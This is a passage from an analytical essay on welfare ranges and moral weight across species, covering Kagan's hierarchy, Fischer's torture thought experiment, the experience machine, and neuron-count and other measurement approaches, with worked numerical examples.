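The choice matters a great deal for comparisons between species. Invariabilists measure the human and the pig with the same items and weights, so the ratio of 100 to 300 has a clear meaning. Suppose instead that the three-item list is true of humans and hedonism is true of pigs. We could still compare them by counting a pig's pleasure at the same rate as a human's. The pig would then get 50 ÷ 300 = 0.17, half the invariabilist figure, because its friendships and knowledge no longer count. If a desire theory is true of pigs, there may be no shared item to connect the two scales.

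Combining theories in this way also makes the comparison depend on where one draws the line between kinds. If a list theory is true of great apes but not of monkeys, an ape's friendships add to its welfare range while a monkey's very similar friendships do not. Variabilists need to explain why such a small difference in minds would have this effect.

### Goods that take a lifetime

A welfare range describes the states an individual can be in at a time, and some goods on philosophers' lists don't fit this framework. Pleasure fits well, since a person can feel it at noon and not at one o'clock. Friendship and knowledge fit less well because people seem to keep them while asleep. Achievement is harder still to fit, because if a woman spends ten years writing a great novel, it is unclear when the achievement makes her better off.

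Suppose the novel adds as much welfare as 200 units sustained for a year. Spreading this over the ten years of writing adds 20 units to her welfare throughout that period. Spreading it over an 80-year life adds 2.5 units throughout her life. Assigning it all to the day she finishes adds 200 × 365 = 73,000 units on that day. If the pig has no comparable achievements, its relative range is 100 ÷ (300 + 20) = 0.31 on the first method, 0.33 on the second and about 0.001 on the third. The achievement is the same in each case, so these differences come from the choice of method and not from any fact about pigs or people.

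One could avoid the problem by saying that achievement benefits a life as a whole and no particular moment in it. It would then add to a person's capacity for welfare over a lifetime but not to their welfare range. The same might apply to the shape of a life, if a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines. This approach seems the least arbitrary, but anyone using it to compare life-saving charities with animal charities must add these goods separately. A child saved from malaria gains more than a series of good years if she also goes on to raise a family or master a craft. A campaign that improves the lives of hens for a year probably adds very little of this kind, which counts in favour of malaria charities.

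### Moral status

Everything so far concerns how much welfare an individual has at stake. Kagan uses "moral status" for a separate idea, which is how much a given amount of welfare counts. Two individuals in equally intense pain have the same amount at stake. Unitarians say their pains matter equally, while hierarchicalists such as Kagan say they may not.

Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), bases its hierarchical view on two claims. The first is that some individuals have more of the features that make a being count morally at all. The second is that, without a special reason to think otherwise, we should expect those individuals to count for more. These features are psychological capacities such as abstract thought, long-term planning and self-awareness.

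The argument seems to imply that a brilliant adult has a slightly higher status than an average one. Kagan isn't very troubled by this, because the differences between people are tiny compared with those between a person and a fly. He also suggests that the implication can be avoided, because moral rules have to work for people with limited knowledge and motivation, who could not reliably apply a finely graded scale. He therefore expects about half a dozen levels. His illustrative ranking puts persons at the top, followed by animals such as great apes and dolphins, then dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish, reptiles and most birds, and finally insects and spiders. On this ranking, a hen has the same status as a carp. Kagan does not say how much less each level counts than the one above.

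On Kagan's view, humans with very severe cognitive impairments may have a lower status than other people. He softens this by giving some weight to the fact that they could have been persons, but admits that many will still find it hard to accept. He also doesn't think that animals' lower status excuses how people treat them, which he calls a moral horror.

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism is about fairness. Many people think we should give some priority to those who are worse off. If a mouse at its best has far less welfare than an ordinary person, then the mouse is worse off, and this priority might require us to spend large sums to improve the lives of contented mice. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice must count for less. Višak starts from a similar puzzle but concludes that mice and people must have the same welfare range.

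Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, find Kagan's argument compelling but think that unitarians can resist it. Someone who gives priority to the worse off can still consider how much each individual would gain. Suppose $10 could buy a bed net that raises a person's welfare by 30 units or an expensive cheese that raises a mouse's by 2. The mouse would need more than 15 times the person's priority for the cheese to be the better choice. We may also be unable to do much for mice, since leaving out cheese could disturb their habitat. Brouwer and van der Deijl acknowledge that this reply works less well for someone who thinks that everyone should reach some minimum level of welfare. The reply also depends on how steeply priority rises as welfare falls, so it shows only that some versions of the priority view avoid the absurd conclusion.

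Brouwer and van der Deijl also question Kagan's view that agents can count morally without being conscious. They reply that if beliefs and desires are only patterns of behaviour, a thermostat may have simple versions of both. If beings count only because they are conscious, Kagan needs another reason for thinking that greater powers of planning and choice raise their status. Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, agrees with Kagan that individuals count because they are agents, but treats agency as a threshold. On this view, every individual that can act on reasons has the same status, and similar interests count equally.

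### Counting a capacity twice

For a hierarchicalist who adds up welfare, an animal's moral weight is its relative welfare range multiplied by its status. If the range comes from an objective list, the same capacities may determine both the range and the status. A pig's limited knowledge and friendships lower its range because it has less to gain or lose. They also lower its status, so whatever it does gain or lose counts for less.

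Suppose, to take the simplest case, that status is proportional to the capacities on the three-item list. The pig's range and status are both 0.33, so its moral weight is 0.11. The carp's is 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.03. If researchers discovered that pigs can reach 0.4 of the human span for knowledge rather than 0.1, the pig's range would rise by 30%, from 0.33 to 0.43. Its moral weight would rise by 69%, from 0.11 to 0.19, because the discovery would increase both its range and its status.

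Brouwer and van der Deijl think this is unfair to animals and unnecessary, because a person already has more at stake than a pig in most choices between them. They think status looks irrelevant when the same amount is at stake for each. In their example, a villain forces us to inflict a set amount of pain on either a human or an animal, and whichever one we choose will forget it straight afterwards. The human's ability to appreciate fine art does not seem to make the human's pain any worse.

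Kagan could avoid the double counting by basing status only on capacities that have no effect on welfare. But he would then find it hard to explain why those capacities should affect how much an individual's pain matters. He could also reply that using a fact twice is not always a mistake. People who give priority to the worse off use welfare once to measure a benefit and again to decide how much it counts, and they have a separate reason for each use. Kagan's reason for the second use is the argument about contented mice. If Brouwer and van der Deijl have answered that argument, the case for a second discount is much weaker.

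The problem can also arise by accident. Someone might start with a hedonist range of 0.5 for pigs and apply a status discount because pigs lack deep friendships and advanced knowledge. But that person may think friendship and knowledge are part of welfare. If so, they should replace the hedonist range with a list-based one, which already accounts for the lack of these goods, and drop the status discount.

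## How much non-hedonic goods add to the human range

Replacing hedonism with an objective list theory greatly lowers a hen's relative welfare range only if the non-hedonic goods on the list are a large part of human welfare. Bob Fischer tries to set an upper limit on their share by asking whether goods such as friendship and knowledge could make up for being tortured. Critics argue that people would be wrong to give up those goods for perfect pleasure in Nozick's experience machine. This implies a lower limit, which can be higher than Fischer's upper limit.

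Friendship usually brings pleasure, which already counts toward the hedonic part of the range. The disagreement is about how much friendship adds beyond that pleasure.

### The argument about Tim

In *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, written for Rethink Priorities, Fischer imagines Tim, who has friends, love, knowledge and practical skills but is in extraordinarily intense physical pain. Fischer argues that Tim's welfare is below neutral despite these goods. Anyone who disagrees has to say that Tim would be better off living through an extra day of torture than dying a day sooner, even if that day changed nothing else in his life.

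Let H be the width of the human hedonic range, from the worst pain to the best pleasure, and let N be the most that all the other goods together can add at one time. Fischer assumes that the hedonic range is symmetrical, so the worst pain is at −H/2. If Tim keeps all the other goods and is still below neutral, then:

−H/2 + N < 0, so N < H/2

The whole range, H + N, is therefore less than 1.5H. If H is 100, for example, the pain puts Tim at −50, the other goods add less than 50, and the whole range is less than 150.

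Fischer then relaxes this limit in two steps. First, torture may destroy some of the non-hedonic goods, since Tim can hardly exercise his autonomy while it lasts. If there are ten such goods of equal value and torture removes five, only N/2 is left to offset the pain. N could then be as large as H, and the range as large as 2H. Second, there may be non-hedonic bads, such as being violated, which extend the range downwards. If they match the goods in size, they could add as much as another H, raising the limit to 3H.

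A hen whose hedonic range is a tenth of a human's has a relative range of 0.1 under hedonism. If she can have no non-hedonic goods or bads, and the human range is 3H, her relative range falls to 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.03. Fischer thinks a factor of three is too generous, because Tim's friends and knowledge seem to leave him far from neutral. If the half of his non-hedonic goods that survives torture makes up for only a fifth of the pain, N/2 is H/10, and the human range with matching bads is 1.4H. To be cautious, Fischer still allows for a factor of ten, which would put the hen at 0.01.

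The published welfare ranges assume hedonism, so they do not include any such adjustment.

### Whether Tim's day is bad for him

Fischer has met objective list theorists who insist that Tim's life is worth living even during the torture, and someone at one of Fischer's talks called it one of the better lives. Fischer suspects that they are confusing a meaningful life with one that is good for the person living it. Martyrs may lead very meaningful lives, but people admire them partly because they give up so much of their own welfare.

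Others point out that many people with terrible lives want to go on living. That wish is weak evidence about how well they are doing on a given day, because they may hope to recover, fear death or want to be there for their children. Fischer's example of an extra day of torture is meant to exclude such reasons.

One commenter made Tim's situation more concrete by giving him frostbite on an expedition to the North Pole. His companions have been his best friends since elementary school, he talks to his high-school sweetheart every day, and he is keeping a promise to his grandfather. These details make it easier to believe that Tim is above neutral. But if he can enjoy a phone call, he is probably not in the worst pain possible. Fischer said he stopped thinking of Tim as above neutral once he imagined him shivering uncontrollably with his muscles in spasm.

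Fischer also made the good point in reply that if Tim is a borderline case, we have still learned roughly how large the other goods are. Suppose Tim keeps all of these goods and there are equally large non-hedonic bads. For the range to reach 10H, N would have to be 4.5H, and Tim's welfare under torture would be 4.5H − 0.5H = 4H, which is eight times as far above neutral as the best possible pleasure alone could take him. Someone can think that Tim's life is worth living without believing that his welfare is anywhere near that high.

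In Fischer's second test, Tim accepts a day of torture now in return for an extra normal day at the end of his life. Fischer thinks this would obviously be a bad deal. If so, the limit is tighter than the one he draws, because the normal day is also worth something. Suppose Tim has half of the other goods on each day, and no net pleasure on the normal day. The two days together are worth N − H/2, so the deal is bad only if N is less than H/2. If the other bads are as large as the other goods, the range is then below 2H instead of 3H.

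### What torture leaves intact

Fischer's limit is more vulnerable to the objection that torture ruins almost everything. If Tim keeps a fraction k of the other goods, measured by their value, then kN < H/2. With matching bads, this gives:

range < H × (1 + 1/k)

Fischer's assumption that k is one half depends on all ten goods having equal weight. If autonomy and the other goods that torture removes make up 80% of the value on the list, k is 0.2 and the limit rises to 6H. The limit reaches 10H when k is one ninth, so Fischer's cautious figure of 10H holds as long as Tim keeps at least a ninth of the value on the list.

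Whether Tim keeps his non-hedonic goods while being tortured depends on what having a good involves. Fischer points out that people can still have friends while being tortured. But Tim cannot enjoy his friends' company or do anything for them. If friendship is good for people mainly because of what friends do together, he has lost most of its value. The same goes for knowledge if its value lies in thinking about what one knows. A list theorist who takes this view of most goods could reasonably put k below a ninth.

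People with severe chronic pain may also lose friends and give up hobbies that meant a lot to them, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to their welfare comes from the pain itself.

### Symmetry and adding up

The argument limits the value of the other goods by comparing them with the worst pain, so the limit rises if the worst pain is further from neutral than the best pleasure. Suppose the human hedonic range runs from −90 to 10. If Tim keeps half of the other goods, they could be worth up to 180 in total, and with matching bads the full range could be as wide as 100 + 360 = 460. That is 4.6H, compared with 3H on a symmetrical scale. Even if the whole hedonic range were below neutral, the full range could be at most 5H. Without symmetry, the multiplier still can't exceed ten unless torture also removes well over half of the goods.

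The assumption that goods and bads add up matters more. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the general view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, but acknowledges that this view seems unpopular in ethics and economics. In *Value Holism*, Chappell argues that we cannot work out what a good is worth in isolation. For example, how much having a child adds to someone's life may depend on whether they have already had a similar good.

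If pain reduces the value of non-hedonic goods, Tim's case doesn't show how much they can add to the welfare of someone who isn't in pain. Suppose they can add 300 units for someone who feels wonderful but only 20 for someone in agony. If H is 100, running from −50 to 50, Tim's welfare is −50 + 20 = −30, which is below neutral, as Fischer says. But the best possible state is 50 + 300 = 350, so the range is 400, or 4H, even without any non-hedonic bads. Fischer's simple argument would have put it below 1.5H. Hybrid theories have this structure because they count such goods only when people enjoy them.

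Tim's case is also uninformative if torture is a special kind of bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a common intuition that no good can counterbalance torture-level suffering. Anyone who shares it will agree that Tim is below neutral, but would think so however valuable his friendships were, so their verdict sets no limit on N. The intuition also makes it doubtful that pain and friendship belong on one numerical scale, which both Fischer and his critics need in order to speak of a multiplier.

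### From Tim to other animals

To apply the result to animals, Fischer assumes that the same theory of welfare is true of every species. He infers that if moving from hedonism to an objective list at most triples the human range, it should not change any animal's range by more than a factor of three either. This inference would fail for an animal that has very faint feelings but knows its surroundings well. Suppose the human's hedonic range is 100 and the animal's is 1, and non-hedonic goods and bads add 200 to the human's range and 20 to the animal's. The animal's range then grows from 1 to 21, and its range relative to the human's rises from 0.01 to 21 ÷ 300 = 0.07.

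Fischer's lower limit for the hen requires much weaker assumptions. If the human range at most triples and the hen's does not shrink, her relative range is at least a third of its hedonist value, so 0.03 is the worst case for her. If non-hedonic goods and bads added even 5% as much to her range as to the human range, her relative range would be (10 + 10) ÷ 300, or about 0.07. Someone who shares Dung's assumption that conscious experience mainly determines the wellbeing of most animals will expect the true value to be closer to 0.03.

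Fischer adds that the limit applies only to the effect of changing theories of welfare. The abilities that let people contemplate theories might also make their pleasures and pains more intense. That would widen the gap between humans and hens, but it would do so under hedonism too.

### The experience machine as a rival test

A commenter named Leonard answered Fischer's argument with a version of the experience machine. Sarah can have blissful experiences in the machine or a moderately good life outside it, with a limited amount of friendship, knowledge and other non-hedonic goods. Many people would say she should stay out for her own sake. If they are right, a limited amount of non-hedonic goods can be worth more than the best possible pleasure.

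Suppose Sarah's life outside contains a fraction f of the attainable non-hedonic goods and no net pleasure. The machine gives her the best possible pleasure, H/2, and none of the other goods. If she is right to refuse, then fN > H/2, and with matching bads:

range > H × (1 + 1/f)

This is the formula for Tim with the inequality reversed, so one table covers both. The values of N and the human range are upper limits if the fraction is the share of goods that Tim keeps, and lower limits if it is the share that Sarah has. The last column assumes that the hen can have none of the other goods or bads.

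| Fraction of non-hedonic goods | N | Human range with matching bads | Hen at 0.1 under hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5H | 2H | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | H | 3H | 0.033 |
| 0.25 | 2H | 5H | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 5H | 11H | 0.009 |

If Tim keeps half of the goods and is below neutral, the human range is less than 3H. If Sarah has a quarter of them and is right to refuse, the range is more than 5H, which contradicts the first result. On a symmetrical, additive scale, the two judgements are compatible only if Tim keeps a smaller fraction of the goods than Sarah has. For example, if he keeps a fifth and she has a quarter, the range is between 5H and 6H.

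Sarah's and Tim's cases are easier to reconcile if the hedonic scale is lopsided. With a hedonic range from −90 to 10, Sarah's refusal with a quarter of the goods requires only that N exceeds 40, while Tim's case with half of them requires that N is below 180. The range is then between 1.8H and 4.6H. Leonard observed that bad experiences seem to count for more than good ones in trade-offs like these, as we would expect if the scale were lopsided.

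Leonard also suggested that the objection might not matter much in practice, because decisions about farm animals are mostly about suffering. This is right when we compare a hen's pain with a human's, but not when the alternative is to save a human life, since the years saved would contain friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure.

### Fischer's replies to Leonard

Fischer thought an objective list theorist would presumably not call Sarah's life in the machine bad on balance. He took this to mirror Tim's case, because lacking non-hedonic goods cannot push Sarah below neutral, just as having them cannot lift Tim above it. He concluded that these goods play no greater role in welfare than pleasure and pain do.

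This reply limits only the size of the bads, not the goods. Going without a good, unlike suffering a bad, leaves Sarah at zero on that part of the scale. Suppose H is 200 and N is 1,000. In the machine, Sarah has 100 units of pleasure and nothing else, so her life is clearly positive, even though the goods she has given up can be worth ten times as much as the best pleasure. Only bads such as being deceived could push her below neutral, so Fischer's observation shows that any bads the machine involves total less than 100 units. He could extend this limit to the goods by assuming that goods and bads match. But he introduced that assumption as a concession to his critics, without arguing for it, and the machine may involve only a few of the possible bads.

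Leonard argued that Sarah might be better off outside the machine with only slight pleasure and the non-hedonic goods of almost any ordinary life. Fischer replied with an example in which her hedonic scale runs from −100 to 100 and her total scale from −300 to 300, in line with his factor of three. She would get 100 in the machine. Outside, 25 units of pleasure and half of the 200 available from other goods would give her 125, so she should refuse the machine.

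On these numbers, refusing the machine is compatible with a factor of three, but only because Fischer gives Sarah half of the attainable non-hedonic goods. With a quarter, she would have 25 + 50 = 75 outside the machine and should plug in. On his numbers, she should refuse only if she has more than 37.5% of these goods. Leonard replied that the question was now how close Sarah comes to having all of them, which is hard to know.

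Leonard is right about this. A person with a few close friends may have most of the friendship that can benefit anyone, but they know only a tiny fraction of what there is to know. If each further piece of knowledge adds less than the one before, an ordinary life might still contain more than half of N. If every piece adds the same amount, f is close to zero for everyone, and a justified refusal would imply an enormous human range. For the human range to exceed Fischer's allowance of ten on a symmetrical scale, Sarah must be right to refuse while having less than about a ninth of the goods. This is much easier to believe if the benefit from knowledge has no upper limit than if a well-read person already has most of it.

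### What the surveys measure

Most participants in two surveys preferred reality to the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports 84% in a survey by Weijers and 71% in one by Hindriks and Douven, who used a shorter version of the story. Some participants may just have disliked the procedure, so Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, also tested less invasive options, such as a pill that produces the experiences.

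Attachment to one's present life is another possible explanation. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to reduce this bias with a new scenario in which participants decided what someone called Boris should do. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5% of the 82 participants thought that Boris should choose the machine.

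Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's experience machine by telling students that their present lives were simulated and asking if they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, so the percentages are imprecise. But if people refused Nozick's machine only because they valued reality, far more of the students should have unplugged. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) discusses status quo bias and risk aversion as influences on these choices.

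Preferring one's current life need not be a bias, however. *Experience machine experiments* takes up Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep the relationships they already have, and that this may be rational. If so, their refusals to enter the machine are still evidence that something other than pleasure is good for them. Some may also be thinking of the family they would leave behind, so their refusals would partly reflect concern for other people's welfare.

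These percentages don't give a value for N. A nearly even split over Boris might mean that the two lives are about equally good for him, so that fN is close to H/2. If participants imagined him with a quarter of the attainable goods, N would then be about 2H, and the range with matching bads would be about 5H. But a split can also come from two groups with firm, opposite views, and we don't know what fraction of the goods either group had in mind.

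Refusals may also lead us to overestimate N because people in the machine are deceived. If being deceived is a non-hedonic bad worth a tenth of all such bads, the condition for Sarah to refuse becomes (f + 0.1) × N > H/2. With f at 0.25, the lower limit on the range falls from 5H to about 3.9H. The machine's pleasures might also be worth less because they rest on false beliefs, which would explain refusals even if non-hedonic goods were small.

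Nozick's machine also lasts for the rest of a person's life, whereas a welfare range concerns welfare at a single time. Someone may refuse the machine because they want to raise a family or finish a book, and these lifetime goods may add nothing to the range. A machine that lasted one day would avoid this problem, but Sarah would keep her friends and most of her knowledge that day, so she would give up much less than all the non-hedonic goods.

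### What would settle the matter

The surveys above are about pleasure, so they do not test the judgement about Tim. A more useful survey would describe a stranger's day, state which other goods the stranger has, and rule out any effect on later days or other people. Researchers could then vary the pain until participants judged the day to be neither good nor bad for the stranger. If participants judged the day neutral when the stranger had half of the goods and a pain 40% as bad as the worst pain, N/2 would equal 0.4 × H/2, so N would be 0.4H and the range with matching bads would be 1.8H.

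Repeating the exercise at several levels of pain and pleasure would test whether the value of non-hedonic goods adds to the value of pleasure and pain without depending on it. If friendship seemed worth about as much to someone with a toothache as to someone at a party, Fischer's method would be better supported. If its value fell sharply as the pain increased, Tim's case would be little evidence about the top of the range. The researchers would need a scale on which one pain can be 40% as bad as another, and participants who have never been tortured may badly misjudge the worst pain.

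Even good survey data would not settle whether a tortured man still has the good of friendship, or whether knowledge can go on adding to a person's welfare without limit. The answers to these philosophical questions fix k and f, and so determine whether the human range is about twice as wide as its hedonic part or more than ten times as wide. A hedonist can also accept every survey result and reply that people who refuse the experience machine are mistaken about what is good for them.

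## Whether evidence can put different species on one scale

Fischer's limits on the value of friendship and knowledge start from a hedonist ratio, such as 0.1 for the hen, so any error in that ratio carries over to them. The philosopher Heather Browning doubts that current evidence can establish such ratios for very different species. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023), she imagines a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for ten lungfish to hide under or a heated rock for one lion. Scientists can measure how much the logs improve a lungfish's life on the lungfish's own scale, but they have no formula for converting lungfish units into lion units like the one for converting Fahrenheit into Celsius.

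### Two otters

The problem already arises between two members of one species. Suppose Browning gives two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, some crayfish and combines their vocalisations and heart rates into a single score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy scores 100. Paddy may enjoy the crayfish more, or Sneezy may enjoy them just as much and show it less. Browning says the scores underdetermine the conclusion because they fit both explanations. More scores of the same kind wouldn't help, because any new difference could be explained in either way.

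This doubt is narrower than doubt about whether otters feel anything. Browning thinks we can safely assume that the same signs indicate pleasure in both otters, since an animal that approached things it found unpleasant would not survive long. But natural selection does not similarly ensure that the same amount of squeaking indicates the same amount of pleasure in both.

To compare the otters, Browning has to hold one source of variation fixed. She could assume that they have a similar capacity for welfare, so that the best and worst they can feel are the same. Testing them in many situations gives scores from 15 to 350 for Paddy and from 2 to 180 for Sneezy. Paddy's 200 is then (200 − 15) ÷ 335 = 55% of the way up her scale, and Sneezy's 100 is (100 − 2) ÷ 178 = 55% of the way up his, so they like the yabbies equally. Or she could assume that their responses are similar, so that a given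 score means the same amount of welfare in both. Paddy then enjoys the yabbies about twice as much, and Sneezy's welfare range is 178 ÷ 335 = 53% of hers.

### Where the assumptions break down

Similar brains and a shared evolutionary history support the assumption of similar capacity. The brain structures that produce feelings appear to have a common origin across mammals, so the assumption is reasonable for two otters and perhaps for an otter and a dog, but much less so for a lion and a lungfish. Browning finds that the few welfare scientists who write about comparing species tend to make this assumption without defending it. The assumption is also useless for estimating welfare ranges, because it sets them equal from the start, so no measurement could show that they differ.

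The assumption of similar response allows ranges to differ, but it requires an indicator to mean the same thing in both animals, and often it doesn't. Rats urinate and defecate in a new place because they are afraid, while mice do it to leave scent marks. Tethering lowers stress hormones in bulls and raises them in pigs. Prey animals often stay silent when in pain to avoid alerting predators. Browning expects indicators such as heart rate to be more comparable than behaviour, because the bodily mechanisms behind them vary less between species.

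Agreement between several indicators would be better evidence. If Paddy outscored Sneezy on heart rate, vocalisation and stress hormones, and a separate mechanism produced each, all three would be unlikely to overstate Paddy's pleasure. But if a single brain signal drove all three, they would count as one piece of evidence. Researchers can test for this by tracing the pathways and checking how closely the indicators rise and fall together.

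The philosopher Leonard Dung doubts that this kind of agreement can reveal much about welfare ranges, because the highest value an indicator can reach depends mostly on things other than feeling. A mouse's heart beats several times as fast as a person's, but we don't infer from this that mice have stronger emotions. Dung therefore predicts that researchers will not find one species reaching more extreme values than another across many indicators.

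The Moral Weight Project's proxies have the same problem. Browning treats proxies for sentience as a special case of the similar-response assumption, because they have to relate to welfare capacity in the same way in every species. For instance, reversal learning would have to be as good a sign of intense feeling in a bee as in a pig.

Some decisions don't require a precise ratio. Suppose the logs would raise the welfare of each of the ten lungfish by a tenth of its range, and the rock would raise the lion's by a fifth of its range. If a lungfish's range is r times a lion's, the logs add 10 × 0.1 × r = r lion ranges and the rock adds 0.2. The manager only needs to judge whether a lungfish's range is more than a fifth of a lion's. Browning argues more generally that a comparison only has to be reliable enough for its purpose.

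If even that judgement is impossible, she suggests changing the decision rule. The manager could treat each animal's best possible life as equally important, which is a moral choice and not a measurement. Economists often prefer the Pareto rule, under which any change that benefits someone and harms no one is an improvement. But both the logs and the rock meet that standard, so the manager cannot use it to choose between them.

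### Counting neurons

Neuron counts are attractive because researchers can measure them in any species. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so a simple neuron rule gives a human's welfare 390 times the weight of a chicken's. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, compares raising ten people by two points on a ten-point welfare scale with raising 5,000 chickens by two points on theirs. The people gain 20 units and the chickens 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390 = 25.6, so the rule favours the chickens. (Shriver's report gives 12.8 and concludes that it favours the people, but this is an arithmetical slip.)

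The neuron-count rule is justified only if having more neurons makes welfare matter more, and Shriver found surprisingly few explicit arguments for this. One possible argument is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent and therefore have more moral weight. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. A brain's processing power also depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are and how fast they signal, and some of these factors favour small brains. Nobody can yet measure all of them for a whole brain, so a more accurate rule would lose the advantage of being measurable. The link from intelligence to moral weight is also doubtful, since few people would discount a child's pain because the child scores lower on intelligence tests.

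Another argument is that more neurons produce stronger feelings. Studies of people do not show this consistently. One found that part of the cortex was thicker in people more sensitive to heat and cold pain, but chronic pain more often goes with reduced brain volume in areas linked to pain. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm to recognise acute physical pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy. It relied on areas where activity fell as well as areas where it rose, which suggests that the pattern of activity matters more than the amount. Brian Tomasik has proposed that the strength of a feeling might depend on the proportion of neurons that are active. An animal with a small brain almost wholly occupied by pain could then suffer more than one with a large brain only partly occupied by it.

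These findings weaken the case for multiplying by neuron counts, but they don't show that neuron counts are irrelevant. Shriver acknowledges that brains differ much less between people than between species. The lack of a clear trend among people is therefore weak evidence about the effect of having 390 times as many neurons.

Neuron counts are a weak guide to how many important capacities an animal has. Every mental capacity requires some minimum number of neurons, but bees play, learn flexibly and recognise objects across different senses with very small brains. If the capacities are what matter, researchers can test for them directly.

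A more speculative argument is that large brains contain many conscious subsystems, each with its own moral weight. Its defenders usually call this unlikely but enormously important if true. Shriver replies that other unlikely possibilities may support the opposite conclusion. Chickens' brains would presumably contain such subsystems too, which would reduce humans' advantage.

Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* concludes that the arguments from intelligence, stronger feelings and minimum thresholds all fail, but still recommends using neuron counts as one input among several. Giving neuron counts a small weight is defensible, since they carry some information about processing power, but basing a comparison on them alone would be hard to defend.

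### The formula of Budolfson and Spears

Neuron counts need not enter a calculation in direct proportion. Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, propose estimating an individual's lifetime welfare as:

welfare = n^ψ × f × δ

Here n is a measurable proxy such as the number of neurons, f is how well the individual is doing relative to its capacity, and δ is how long it lives. The exponent ψ (psi) sets how steeply capacity rises with the proxy. Doubling the neurons doubles the capacity if ψ is 1 and quadruples it if ψ is 2. An animal's welfare range relative to a human's is its neuron count divided by a human's, raised to the power ψ.

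The table shows how many years of animal life equal one year of human life, if each individual is doing equally well relative to its capacity. Budolfson and Spears use exponents of 1 and 2, and average neuron counts of 250 million for wild mammals, 150 million for birds and 8 million for fish. The columns for 0 and 0.5 apply their formula to other exponents.

| | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 |
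|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 1 | 19 | 344 | 118,000 |
| Birds | 1 | 24 | 573 | 329,000 |
| Fish | 1 | 104 | 10,750 | 116 million |

Exponents of 1 and 2 probably cover less of the range of principled views than Budolfson and Spears think, because they leave out every view on which capacity rises more slowly than the number of neurons. An exponent of 0 gives Višak's position, that all sentient animals have the same welfare range. The Moral Weight Project's median of 0.332 for chickens corresponds to an exponent of about 0.18.

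Budolfson and Spears model the exponent, ψ, on one in economics that sets how quickly extra consumption stops adding to a person's welfare. Economists have some evidence about their exponent, for example from the risks people take with money, but no comparable evidence about ψ. The formula therefore defines the unknown more precisely but doesn't supply its value. An analyst can still use it to test policies by running a cost-benefit calculation with many exponents and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Budolfson and Spears also allow proxies other than neuron counts, which they recommend mainly for global analyses that put animals into a few broad groups such as mammals and insects.

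### What evolution implies about intensity

In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities on the intensity of feelings, Jason Schukraft infers that evolution probably didn't produce species whose feelings are all almost imperceptible or all overwhelming. If feelings evolved to motivate useful behaviour, a species that felt everything faintly would be poorly motivated, and one that was overwhelmed by every feeling would be too distracted to look after itself.

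Even if the evolutionary argument is right, it leaves open how intense a honey bee's feelings can be. Schukraft describes one possibility in which the worst a bee can feel is like stubbing a toe and the best is like eating a decent banana, and another in which its pains are worse than any migraine. The argument is compatible with both, because the bee's feelings would still be perceptible in the first case, and it could have mild feelings as well as extreme ones in the second.

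Schukraft also distinguishes the feelings an animal could have from those that are common in its species. Suppose pigs and chickens can both in principle reach any state from −100 to 100, but pigs normally range from −90 to 90 and chickens from −10 to 10. Moving an animal by one point costs $1 inside its normal range and $10 outside it. Starting from neutral, $100 would raise a pig by 91 points and a chicken by 19. A funder who looked only at possible ranges would treat the two species as equal. Evolutionary arguments are probably more relevant to the common states, since natural selection acts on feelings that animals actually have.

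### Comparing forms of consciousness

Dung proposes studying what kinds of conscious experience a species can have, instead of looking for a single indicator of its overall welfare. The proposal builds on a framework by Jonathan Birch and colleagues, who describe animal consciousness along five dimensions. These are how much detail an animal perceives, how rich its good and bad feelings are, how unified its experience is at a given moment, how well that experience connects over time, and how aware it is of itself.

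Dung then asks which features of these dimensions contribute to welfare, and considers intensity of feeling the most important. An animal may also have a wider range if it can have many feelings at once, has more moments of experience per second, or can relive the past and imagine the future. Dung is less sure about self-awareness. Perception without good or bad feeling might count for something, but so little that it would rarely affect a decision.

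Less unified experience could give an animal a wider welfare range. Parts of an octopus's nervous system act with considerable independence, and if an octopus had several separate streams of consciousness, its total welfare might be the sum of theirs. But Rethink Priorities' *Broadening our moral circles* describes the evidence for several subjects in one octopus as insufficient.

Researchers can test some of these dimensions. In one experiment, goldfish fed less often in a part of their tank where they received electric shocks, and less often still when the shocks were stronger. They returned more often as they grew hungrier. The fish apparently weighed the shock against food, which is evidence that they combine different needs in one decision. But we can infer only the relative strength of those needs from choices, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shock hurt.

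Dung acknowledges that current tests of intensity are limited, which is a serious problem for an approach that makes intensity the main component of welfare. The approach also needs weights for combining the dimensions, and Dung suggests finding these with an indicator of overall mood. Animals in a good mood tend to interpret ambiguous signals optimistically, so researchers could learn how much a kind of experience matters to an animal by checking whether it makes the animal more optimistic or pessimistic. Applying the weights to another species would again require one of Browning's similarity assumptions.

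### Intuitions as evidence

With measurements this inconclusive, it is tempting to rely on the common judgement that a person matters more than a pig and a pig more than a lobster. People disagree greatly about the numbers, however. *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* compares a survey by the blogger Scott Alexander with an attempted replication by a commenter known as Tibbar. Both asked how many animals of a given species are morally equivalent to one human. The median answers were:

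| Species | Tibbar (263 people) | Alexander (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
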